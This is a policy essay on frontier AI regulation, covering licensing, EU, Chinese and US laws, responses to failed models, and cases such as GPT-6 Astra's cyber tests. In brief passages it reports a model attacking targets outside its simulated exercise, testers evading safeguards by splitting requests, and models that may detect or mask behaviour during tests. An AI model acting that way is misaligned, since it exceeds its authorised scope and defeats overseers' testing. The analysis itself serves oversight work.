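The European Union's AI Act contains more of the powers on the list than the other Western laws. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that may include the source code. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can call on the developer to reduce it. It can also have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

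A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission may also accept a developer's commitments and make them binding, which is perhaps the closest existing arrangement to London's compact.

Europe lacks the power that defines a gate, which is the power to require permission before launch. A developer has to assess its model and reduce the risks, but if the evidence is unclear on launch day, the developer can still release the model, and the Commission then has to build a case against it.

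China, by contrast, already has a working gate. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures require a filing rather than a license, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. A demand for regulatory approval would therefore have been familiar to a Chinese signatory of the Oxford statement.

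However, the Chinese gate mainly screens for other dangers. The technical guidance that China's standards committee published in 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Most of the rest concern discrimination, commercial wrongs and personal rights. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A model could therefore give 100 bad answers and pass, which may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate text but would not be for instructions on making a virus. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so an internal research model like the one in the Hugging Face intrusion would not need to pass.

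AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three American state laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

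Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can show that a company broke its own framework, but the law gives neither the auditor nor the state the power to block a model's release.

The state penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is about thirteen minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.2 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

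California may soon have stronger powers. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for baseline safety standards and independent testing throughout development. They would also let officials immediately shut down a model in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that the governor-elect has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing its existing law already affect AI governance elsewhere.

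Britain has none of these powers. Its government said in 2024 that it would pass a law regulating developers of the most powerful models, but it has not yet done so.

### Washington's approvals without a licence

The American federal government has no statute for frontier models either, yet in 2026 it held back releases by two leading developers. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government's access period may therefore end well before the public release.

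The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities, so developers can't look up the standard. The definition also seems to exclude a model that is very good at virology but unremarkable at hacking.

Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading it as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepted the description of the structure as voluntary, but warned that it could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly or the review was too short to find the risks.

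By then the administration had used a compulsory power. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Americans lost access too, presumably because a company that serves millions of people online can't easily tell which of them are foreign nationals.

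Two weeks later, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly, and said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" on social media. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* tells this story and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a persistent critic of the president, and part of its argument is an inference that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI described its decision as part of an "ongoing engagement" with the government, but the inference is reasonable because it is difficult to refuse a request from an agency that has just taken a competitor's product off the market.

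This was still not a licence in the strict sense, because no law made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 without approval. But the government had nearly as much power over the outcome as a licensing authority, with hardly any of the rules that normally accompany that power. It published no standard of proof. The order states that it creates no enforceable right against the United States, so a developer could not use it to demand a decision or reasons, though it might be able to sue under other laws.

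According to the same think tank, the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The practice appears to have continued. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". Developers have kept releasing models. Anthropic, for example, put a successor to Fable on general sale in November.

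The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In the newest measure, Hashim and colleagues write, the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Audits in Illinois begin a year later. Congress has passed no law requiring such auditors, so the deadline seems to rest on the same mixture of request and implied pressure as the framework. Even if every developer complied, the government would gain better information but no legal power to refuse a release, and the value of that information would depend on what the auditors can see and whom they report to.

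### The bills before Congress

Three proposals would write government testing into law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what happens when officials have not yet found a problem.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would create a full licence. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so it could not release the model if the regulator did not respond. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers, would do the testing. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the bill on 3 December.

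The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This looks more like mandatory standards with a veto than licensing, and Hashim and colleagues do not call it licensing. They still consider SAFE the strongest of the three, partly because it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

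In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy said that AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The *Science* paper also puts the burden of proof on companies, though it would require more evidence from them. The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after Congress passed it.

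Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text, which Trahan has since revised, provides for licensing verification organisations but not models. The developer writes a framework for managing catastrophic risk and uses it to decide whether to release a model. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier then assesses whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate.

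The July text also set an unusually explicit standard, under which mitigation was acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. A government that followed the *Science* paper and set a fixed limit on risk, perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster, would block it. Under a balancing test, a model with large enough expected benefits can pass no matter how dangerous it is, and the developer supplies most of the evidence on benefits.

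Like SAFE, FRONTIER has an emergency power. In its July guide to the bill, Trahan's office (2026) explained that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The bill defined an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Read literally, "imminent" applies to the risk and not to the disaster, so a secretary could argue that any model with a material chance of causing a catastrophe some day already presents an imminent risk. A court might well read the words more narrowly.

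Small changes in such definitions can decide whether a power applies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June, unlike the state laws, did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July text restored that requirement. Under it, if a model carried out a thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each, the $2 billion in damage would not legally count as a catastrophe.

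Some politicians want only the emergency power. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, three senators were negotiating a broader bill. It would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block certain models, subject to a challenge in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

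| Law or proposal | Must a developer get permission before release? | What can the authorities do to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| China's interim measures | In practice, for public services | Decline the filing or act against the service |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Nothing under these laws |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, by its own terms | Nothing under the order; export controls under other law |
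| MONITOR Act | Yes | Withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No, but it must meet federal standards and undergo tests | Block release or issue an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Issue an emergency order |

### The case against licensing

Guha and colleagues at Stanford, who doubted that thresholds would track risk, examined licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing. They argued that AI rules tend to go wrong by not fitting the harm that prompted them or by serving one public value at the expense of another. They also questioned whether governments had the technical means and institutions to make any of the four work.

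The technical doubt about licensing is still serious. There is no agreed description of a safe frontier model, as there is of a competent driver, and the balancing test in the July FRONTIER text shows how much legislators can leave to judgment. The institutional doubt is weaker now that Britain has built a capable testing body in about three years. A government could also begin with a narrow licence, perhaps covering only cyberattack capability, for which the tests are relatively good.

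The most common complaint about licences, which Guha and colleagues also made, is that they favour established companies. If an application costs $5 million, that is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions, which gave people some reason to suspect that the company wanted to keep out new competitors.

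The events of 2026 complicate that suspicion. In June the American government held back two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's blueprint of that month left out the power to block. A legislature can also limit the expensive duties to large companies. Under the July FRONTIER text, outside assessment applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. That would exempt most challengers, even if they built something dangerous.

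Industry may do better by influencing the rules than by resisting them. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The July FRONTIER text had the same thresholds, so they alone can't explain the criticism. But the administration had used export-control law to remove Anthropic's models in June, and a later statute with a demanding test could make such an action harder to defend.

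After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The episode supports the fear of capture. It also shows that publicity can be a remedy, although critics had to rely on a leak. Capture can continue after a law passes. The July FRONTIER text would have made verifiers prove their independence from the AI industry. They would have lost their licences if models they had verified proved inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, which gives them a strong reason to report problems. However, the same text let developers pay for their own annual compliance audits, which gives auditors a reason to understate problems.

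Delay would also do harm. If a developer releases a model every two months and a review takes sixty days, each approval arrives as the next model is ready. Security teams would have to wait for tools that could help them repair their systems, while foreign developers and criminals with stolen models would not. Officials can shorten the wait by starting the review during training, as Bengio and colleagues proposed for auditors, and by letting defenders use the model first. Some delay would remain, and people who want licensing should probably defend it openly as necessary for reviewing models before release.

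Political misuse is harder to answer, because any government could use the power to withhold approval to get something else from a company. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, a trusted partner with early access to new models before an election. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but the administration's long legal fight with Anthropic over defence contracts makes them easier to imagine.

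As a remedy, the think tank wants Congress to pass a statute giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This seems the best reply available, since the abuses the think tank describes are already possible without a licensing law. But a statute would also make the power permanent and more respectable. A hostile official can do a lot of damage by dragging out questions and losing paperwork before there is a refusal for a court to review, so deadlines may protect developers at least as well as appeals do.

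Open-weight developers have the most to lose, and in the United States they may also have the strongest legal defence. American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires official permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a licensing system for exporting encryption software violated the right to free speech, at least for source code. The judges objected to the officials' almost unlimited discretion and to the lack of firm time limits and proper judicial review. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding precedent. Whether a model's parameters count as speech is also an open question. Congress would still be wise to include a published standard, a short deadline and a quick appeal in any licensing requirement for open-weight models.

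The authority could also treat publishing a model's parameters as a separate step. The July FRONTIER text counted this as a possible "substantial modification", which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer might then offer a model as an online service in March and apply to publish the parameters in September, after outsiders had spent six months looking for dangerous abilities. If they found something alarming, the authority could still refuse. Researchers and small companies would have to wait longer for the parameters.

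## What happens when a model fails

When the authority refuses to approve a model, the model stays on the developer's computers, where staff can use it, the company can train it further and thieves can try to copy it. The authority therefore has to decide what may happen to it next, and a sensible decision depends on how the model failed.

### Kinds of failure

The imaginary model described earlier finds and exploits software flaws better than most professionals. If testers confirm that it can break into company networks but fail, after serious effort, to make it do so without an approved account, they have found a dangerous ability behind strong safeguards.

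If testers get past the safeguards, perhaps by splitting an attack into innocent-looking requests, the model is no more capable than if they had failed, but its safeguards need repair. The developer can often strengthen filters and identity checks in a few weeks without retraining the model.

When officials reject a safety case, they have found a fault in the developer's argument but may have learned little about the model. In May 2026, for example, METR rejected part of Anthropic's reasoning without concluding that the company's models were dangerous. After a rejection, a developer may need only one more experiment, or it may find that no experiment supports its claim.

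Test results can be inconclusive, for example because testers ran out of time or suspect that the model detected the test. More testing may settle the matter. Until it does, whether the release goes ahead depends on who bears the burden of proof.

It can be unclear whether a model has crossed a red line, because the list that IDAIS published after the Beijing meeting mixes abilities with actions. IDAIS wrote that no system should be *able* to copy itself without human approval or carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack by itself, but for power-seeking it ruled out *taking* actions. A laboratory test can show that a model has an ability, but actions are harder to classify because a model may take them only in a simulation, where they harm nobody.

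People may also discover a danger after release. By then customers depend on the model and criminals may have used it, so officials have to consider both the harm already done and the harm that switching it off would cause.

Only some of these failures are reasons to keep a model from everyone. For example, a hospital's security team can use a model that finds flaws in the hospital's network. The risk depends on who else can use the model and how soon anyone would notice misuse.

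Automatic refusal would also discourage developers from testing thoroughly for dangerous abilities, since finding one would mean losing the product. Putting the burden of proof on developers reduces this incentive, because a demanding authority shouldn't accept weak tests, but officials won't always be able to tell a weak test from a thorough one.

### Termination, halt and delay

The IDAIS signatories in Oxford proposed the earliest and harshest response, the "immediate termination" of any system that crosses a red line and of "all copies" of it. They asked governments to work together to create and preserve the ability to do this through "rapid and safe" shutdown procedures.

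Termination could mean stopping the computers that run the model or erasing its files. A developer that only stops the computers can start the model again within minutes. One that erases the files has to pay to train the model again, but it still has the data and the method. "Shut-down" suggests stopping the computers, while "all copies" suggests erasing the files.

In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues list several measures that governments could impose on exceptionally capable future systems "until adequate protections are ready". Governments could restrict a system's autonomy, so that it might advise an electricity company but not run the grid. They could also limit who has access, or require security that withstands state-level hackers, which would also protect a halted model from theft. The most severe measure listed is a halt to development and deployment, but governments wouldn't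 have to begin with it.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes that, until regulations are complete, major companies make "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if they find specific red-line capabilities in their systems. For example, a company might promise that if a model can complete a network attack unaided, it will sell access only to verified security teams. The advantage is that the company decides before it has a finished product to lose. The paper also calls for outsiders to scrutinise the commitments, and for regulators to draw on the best ones when setting standards for everyone.

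The *Science* paper calls for safety measures when a model is found to have a red-line capability, whereas the Oxford statement calls for termination when a red line is crossed. The two texts were published seven months apart and share several authors. They are compatible if "crossing" means more than having the capability, but under the Beijing statement's wording on cyberattacks, having it is enough.

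The IDAIS signatories in Venice concentrated on preparing for failure and wanted national safety authorities to agree on tripwires and contingency plans. They didn't define a tripwire, but the term usually means an observation that starts a response without a new debate, such as finding a copy of a model running outside the company's systems. The contingency plan would then specify who acts first.

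Their automatic run-time checks would work on a smaller scale. If a safety case assumes that only approved accounts can use a model, software around the model could check each account and stop the service if one isn't approved. The checks work only while the developer, or someone it trusts, controls that software.

The London plan has the mildest remedy, which is to delay the model's release. The delays are "not necessarily permanent", according to the text from Tsinghua AIR, and they give time to evaluate and repair the risks. The developer can use that time to strengthen its safeguards. Defenders with early access can use it to repair hospital systems and power grids, which may make the model safer to release later even if nobody has changed it.

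In the table, "implied" marks a response that follows from a text's general rule but that the scientists did not spell out.

| Failure | Oxford | *Science* paper | Venice | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability, strong safeguards | Release if regulators are satisfied | Access controls and security against state-level hackers | Full safety case | Early access for defenders, then identity checks |
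| Weak safeguards | No release (implied) | Restrictions or a halt until protections are adequate | No approval, where a state requires it (implied) | Delay and repair |
| Rejected safety case | No release (implied) | No release (implied) | No further training or deployment, where a state requires approval | Not covered |
| Inconclusive result | No release (implied) | Developer has the burden of proof | Same as a rejected case (implied) | Delay for more evaluation |
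| Red line crossed | Immediate termination, including all copies | Measures from if-then commitments, or a halt | Tripwires and contingency plans | Delay above cyber thresholds |
| Danger found after release | Termination if it crosses a red line | Halt to deployment; liability | Monitoring, run-time shutdown and contingency plans | Misuse monitoring and information sharing |

The Beijing signatories offered only "levers" as a response to failure, and did not specify what these were. Concordia AI's list of the Shanghai demands includes safety assurance and verifiable red lines, but no response to a failure.

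### What the scientists left out

None of the texts names the official who would order a halt. In the talk *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, one of the *Science* paper's authors, proposed a national office that registers frontier models and a law against selling, buying or giving away unregistered ones. To halt a model, the office could refuse its registration or cancel it later, a power Hadfield called "a lever you can pull".

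Customers would have to check the register, as banks check their customers and employers check work visas, so officials would not have to find every user of a cancelled model. Hadfield said the mandatory registration in the Oxford recommendations was this kind of scheme. This suggests that at least one participant saw registration as more than a way to inform the government.

Hadfield expected some cheating and black markets, and thought the state should at least be able to prosecute those involved. Internal use is a bigger gap. Cancelling the registration would stop a company from selling its model but not from using it for its own research, because internal use involves no purchase or sale.

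How long a halt would last is also unclear. A halt "until adequate protections are ready" could last indefinitely, or end when an official hastily declares them ready. A fixed period would end whether or not anyone had solved the problem. A legislature could combine the two approaches by limiting the halt to, say, sixty days and allowing an extension only if the authority names the remaining problem.

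The rules for a retest may matter most. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test. If the developer makes superficial changes and resubmits it five times, and the chances are independent, the probability that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer could also train the model on the kind of task it failed, which might teach it to pass without making it safe. A useful rule would require tests the developer has not seen, an explanation of what went wrong, and a record of every earlier failure.

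It is hard to decide how far a halt should restrict a company's internal use of a model. The *Science* paper's halt applies to development and Venice's optional approval covers further training, so both could restrict internal use, while London's delay concerns release. A complete ban on running the model would prevent staff from repairing it. Allowing only repair work, in an isolated environment, seems a reasonable compromise, and the intrusion at Hugging Face shows why the isolation has to be good.

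An order to terminate "all copies" of a failed model clearly covers identical files, but perhaps not a version from a week earlier in training that can do nearly the same things, or a smaller model trained on the failed model's answers. Stolen copies are a harder problem because the order has no effect on a thief, so security has to be in place before a model fails.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a sharp increase in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. That month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network (recounted in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2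 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This is less restrictive than refusing them, because an administrator with an innocent question about a firewall still gets an answer, while an attacker gets only the weaker model's help. But an attacker who disguises a request well enough to pass the filter still gets the stronger model.

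Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as dangerous and in need of better safeguards. Under the Oxford rule, the outcome would have depended on whether the model crossed a red line, but the Oxford signatories hadn't listed any. A government using Beijing's list would have had to decide whether beating a small, weakly defended simulation proved the model could cause "serious financial losses". If the government decided it did, it would have had to terminate every copy, including those defenders were using to repair their software.

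The London signatories, who met in the same month, recommended nearly the opposite, which was to give defenders access before wider deployment. Anthropic did something close to this, except that the company itself set the threshold, chose the defenders and decided when to end the delay. Under Venice's rules, it would also have needed a full safety case for Fable, and perhaps the approval of independent experts. Under the *Science* paper's rules, a government could have accepted the restricted access if the parameters were secure enough.

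The export controls that cut off public access to Fable three days after its launch were probably the closest any government had come to recalling a frontier model. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had to repair the filter, improve its security or simply persuade officials to get them lifted.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

A state evaluator tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, before release. The order of events shows that the releases depended little on the evaluator's public findings.

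| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI pauses GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that the model has "Critical" cyber capability |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases it and publishes its system card |
| 28 September | AISI publishes results of tests done before the release |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network |
| 17 November | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra |
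| 1 December | AISI publishes the network results for both models |

*OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the pause came after Astra triggered OpenAI's safety protocols. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an if-then commitment of the kind Bengio and colleagues wanted. A model reaches the framework's Critical threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that Astra required stronger safeguards and was the first model it had placed at this level.

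OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to only some organisations and limited the version they received to defensive uses, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). It planned to unlock advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

AISI had also examined how the model behaves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model had to complete a cybersecurity exercise and could attack targets outside it. The model attacked outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's cyber filters were off during the tests. Language models simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were affected.

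The institute's own report came 25 days after the release, but OpenAI had some of the institute's findings earlier. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's evaluations of alignment. Both that list and the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) have a separate chapter on internal deployment, so the company treats internal use as a separate stage.

The November test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no weak path for models to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

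GPT-6.2 Astra broke in during all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The test conditions limit what an authority could conclude from the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The cyber safeguards were also off in every run, so the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

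AISI had thus found a dangerous ability without testing the safeguards around it. Its result is a good guide to what someone who stole the model's parameters could do, but not to what an ordinary customer could do.

Twelve reruns without the setup error would cost only about $2,000 in model usage at the median cost per run, although building the network took months. Testing the safeguards would take longer. If twelve attempts with the safeguards on all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 attempts without a single success, which would cost roughly $50,000 at the same price and still cover only the methods the testers tried.

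Under the Oxford rule, OpenAI would have had to satisfy a regulator before either release, but no American regulator had that role. If Beijing's red line applies to the model without its safeguards, the Zero Energy result is strong evidence that both Astra models crossed it, and the combined rule would then have required terminating both. If the line applies to the whole product, the test didn't establish whether they crossed it.

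Bengio and colleagues' measures fit the September release better. OpenAI found the capability, strengthened the safeguards and limited access, but no government is able to judge whether those protections were adequate.

The optional approval in the Venice plan would probably have made the most difference. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from further training of GPT-6 Astra, as its name suggests, OpenAI might have needed approval before creating it. Most of what happened resembled the London plan, including pre-deployment tests, a delay and special access for defenders. But London's signatories also wanted governments to help set the threshold, and a legal compact to make the delay binding.

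If an authority had refused GPT-6.2 Astra in November, attackers able to get past the safeguards could still have used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released and which could break into the same network. The refusal would have denied them a model that was 2.8 times faster and 2.6 times cheaper. To do more, the authority would have had to withdraw GPT-6 Astra too and send its users back to GPT-5.6 Sol. Even that model took part in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, so a model that can't complete a hacking test isn't necessarily safe.

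The newer models also posed more than one kind of hazard. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. An authority that accepted the cyber safeguards would still have had to examine the others, and a model repaired in one area could still fail in another.

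### Why an open-weight release leaves no remedy

Nearly every response described so far works only if someone controls the model. A developer can suspend an account, improve a filter or shut down the service because the model runs on computers the developer owns or supervises. Once the developer publishes the parameters, each user has a separate copy and can ignore any later decision.

Suppose 50,000 people download a model before anyone discovers it is dangerous. Even if 99.9% of them obey an order to delete it, 50 copies remain, and each can be copied without limit. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one have no reason to switch.

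Safeguards built into the model don't help much, since users can remove them with further training. The London signatories described such safeguards as "fragile and routinely bypassed", particularly for open-weight models. If OpenAI had published GPT-6 Astra's parameters in September, AISI's test with the safeguards off would have shown fairly accurately what anyone with enough computers could do.

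The same test result can therefore justify offering a model as a service but not publishing its parameters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has an undiscovered ability that would cause $10 million of damage a day. If the developer offers it as a service and shuts it down after 30 days, the expected damage is $15 million. If the parameters are public and defences take two years to catch up, the expected damage is $365 million. These figures are invented, but the ratio between the two amounts depends only on how long the danger lasts in each case.

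Governments can still reduce the harm a published model can do by repairing vulnerable networks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stocking antiviral drugs, all of which the London signatories recommend anyway. These measures take time, so the signatories thought delays were particularly important for open-weight releases.

*Beyond the binary*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes tiers of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety and the context of its release. More capable models could be shared under suitable conditions, and access would be withheld or restricted where there are credible threats of misuse. Sharing parameters with a few vetted laboratories would keep some of the scientific benefit, but it would also create more places to steal them from. The middle tiers are therefore safer than full publication but harder to reverse than a hosted service.

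Refusing open release deprives people of important benefits. Those who hold a model's parameters can inspect it, adapt it and keep using it when a company changes its prices or a government intervenes, as the American government did with Fable. But because they can keep using it, a mistaken release cannot be corrected. The benefits could easily be worth that risk for a model with modest abilities, but if a model can break into a hardened network, a test that leaves real doubt is a much stronger reason to wait.

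### How drug and aviation regulators handle failure

When the US Food and Drug Administration can't approve a drug application, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies and, where possible, ways to correct them. The company can run another trial and apply again. The agency generally aims to decide on the new application within two or six months, depending on how much new material it contains. An AI developer would benefit from a similar letter, though it would have to describe a dangerous ability without revealing how to pass the next test.

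The agency can also approve a dangerous drug under strict conditions. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. In 1998, the agency approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, but only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. The drug was as dangerous as before, but these conditions reduced the risk by controlling who took it. Identity checks can similarly control who uses a model capable of hacking. However, a stolen model can be used indefinitely, unlike a stolen box of pills, which eventually runs out.

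Aviation offers an example of withdrawal. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the agency estimated internally that, without a repair, the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The agency grounded the aircraft in the United States three days later.

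The grounding lasted twenty months and dealt with most of the questions that the AI scientists left open. The agency had clear authority to order it. Airlines could get permission to fly aircraft without passengers for storage or repair, much like letting a developer run a halted model only to fix it. Older 737s stayed in service because they lacked the software that had failed. Before the aircraft could return, Boeing had to change the software, airlines had to install it and alter some wiring, pilots had to complete new training, and each aircraft had to make a test flight.

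A hosted AI model would be easier to deal with in one respect, because its developer can replace it for every customer at once, without having to repair hundreds of machines at airports around the world.

Other differences make the problem easier in aviation. Investigators traced the crashes to a sensor and a particular piece of software, so regulators could check whether the repair addressed the cause. AI developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, and retraining may hide the behaviour from testers without removing it. Airlines were flying fewer than 400 of the aircraft, all registered, and nobody could secretly run a passenger service with one. No similar register exists for copies of a stolen or published model.

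An AI authority would also have less time to act. In the three days between the second crash and the American grounding, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra working at its median speed could have broken into four networks like Zero Energy, one after another, and an attacker could run many copies. For months before the second crash, the aviation agency had the power to act and an estimate of the danger, but it waited for a repair. An AI authority would be under similar pressure from customers and developers to keep a useful model running, which is a good reason to agree on Venice's tripwires before anyone knows whose model will set them off.

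## Making national gates work across borders

A national ban is harder to enforce on an AI model than on an aircraft, because someone can send a model across a border without officials noticing. When the United States grounded the 737 MAX, foreign airlines couldn't fly it there either, because an aircraft has to land where officials can see it.

If one country refuses to approve the hacking model from the earlier examples, the model's developer might train and run it in a country without a gate and sell access to it over the internet. The first country can order payment firms and internet providers to block the service. This would stop most businesses from using it, but few criminals. A developer elsewhere might also publish the weights of an equally capable model for anyone to download.

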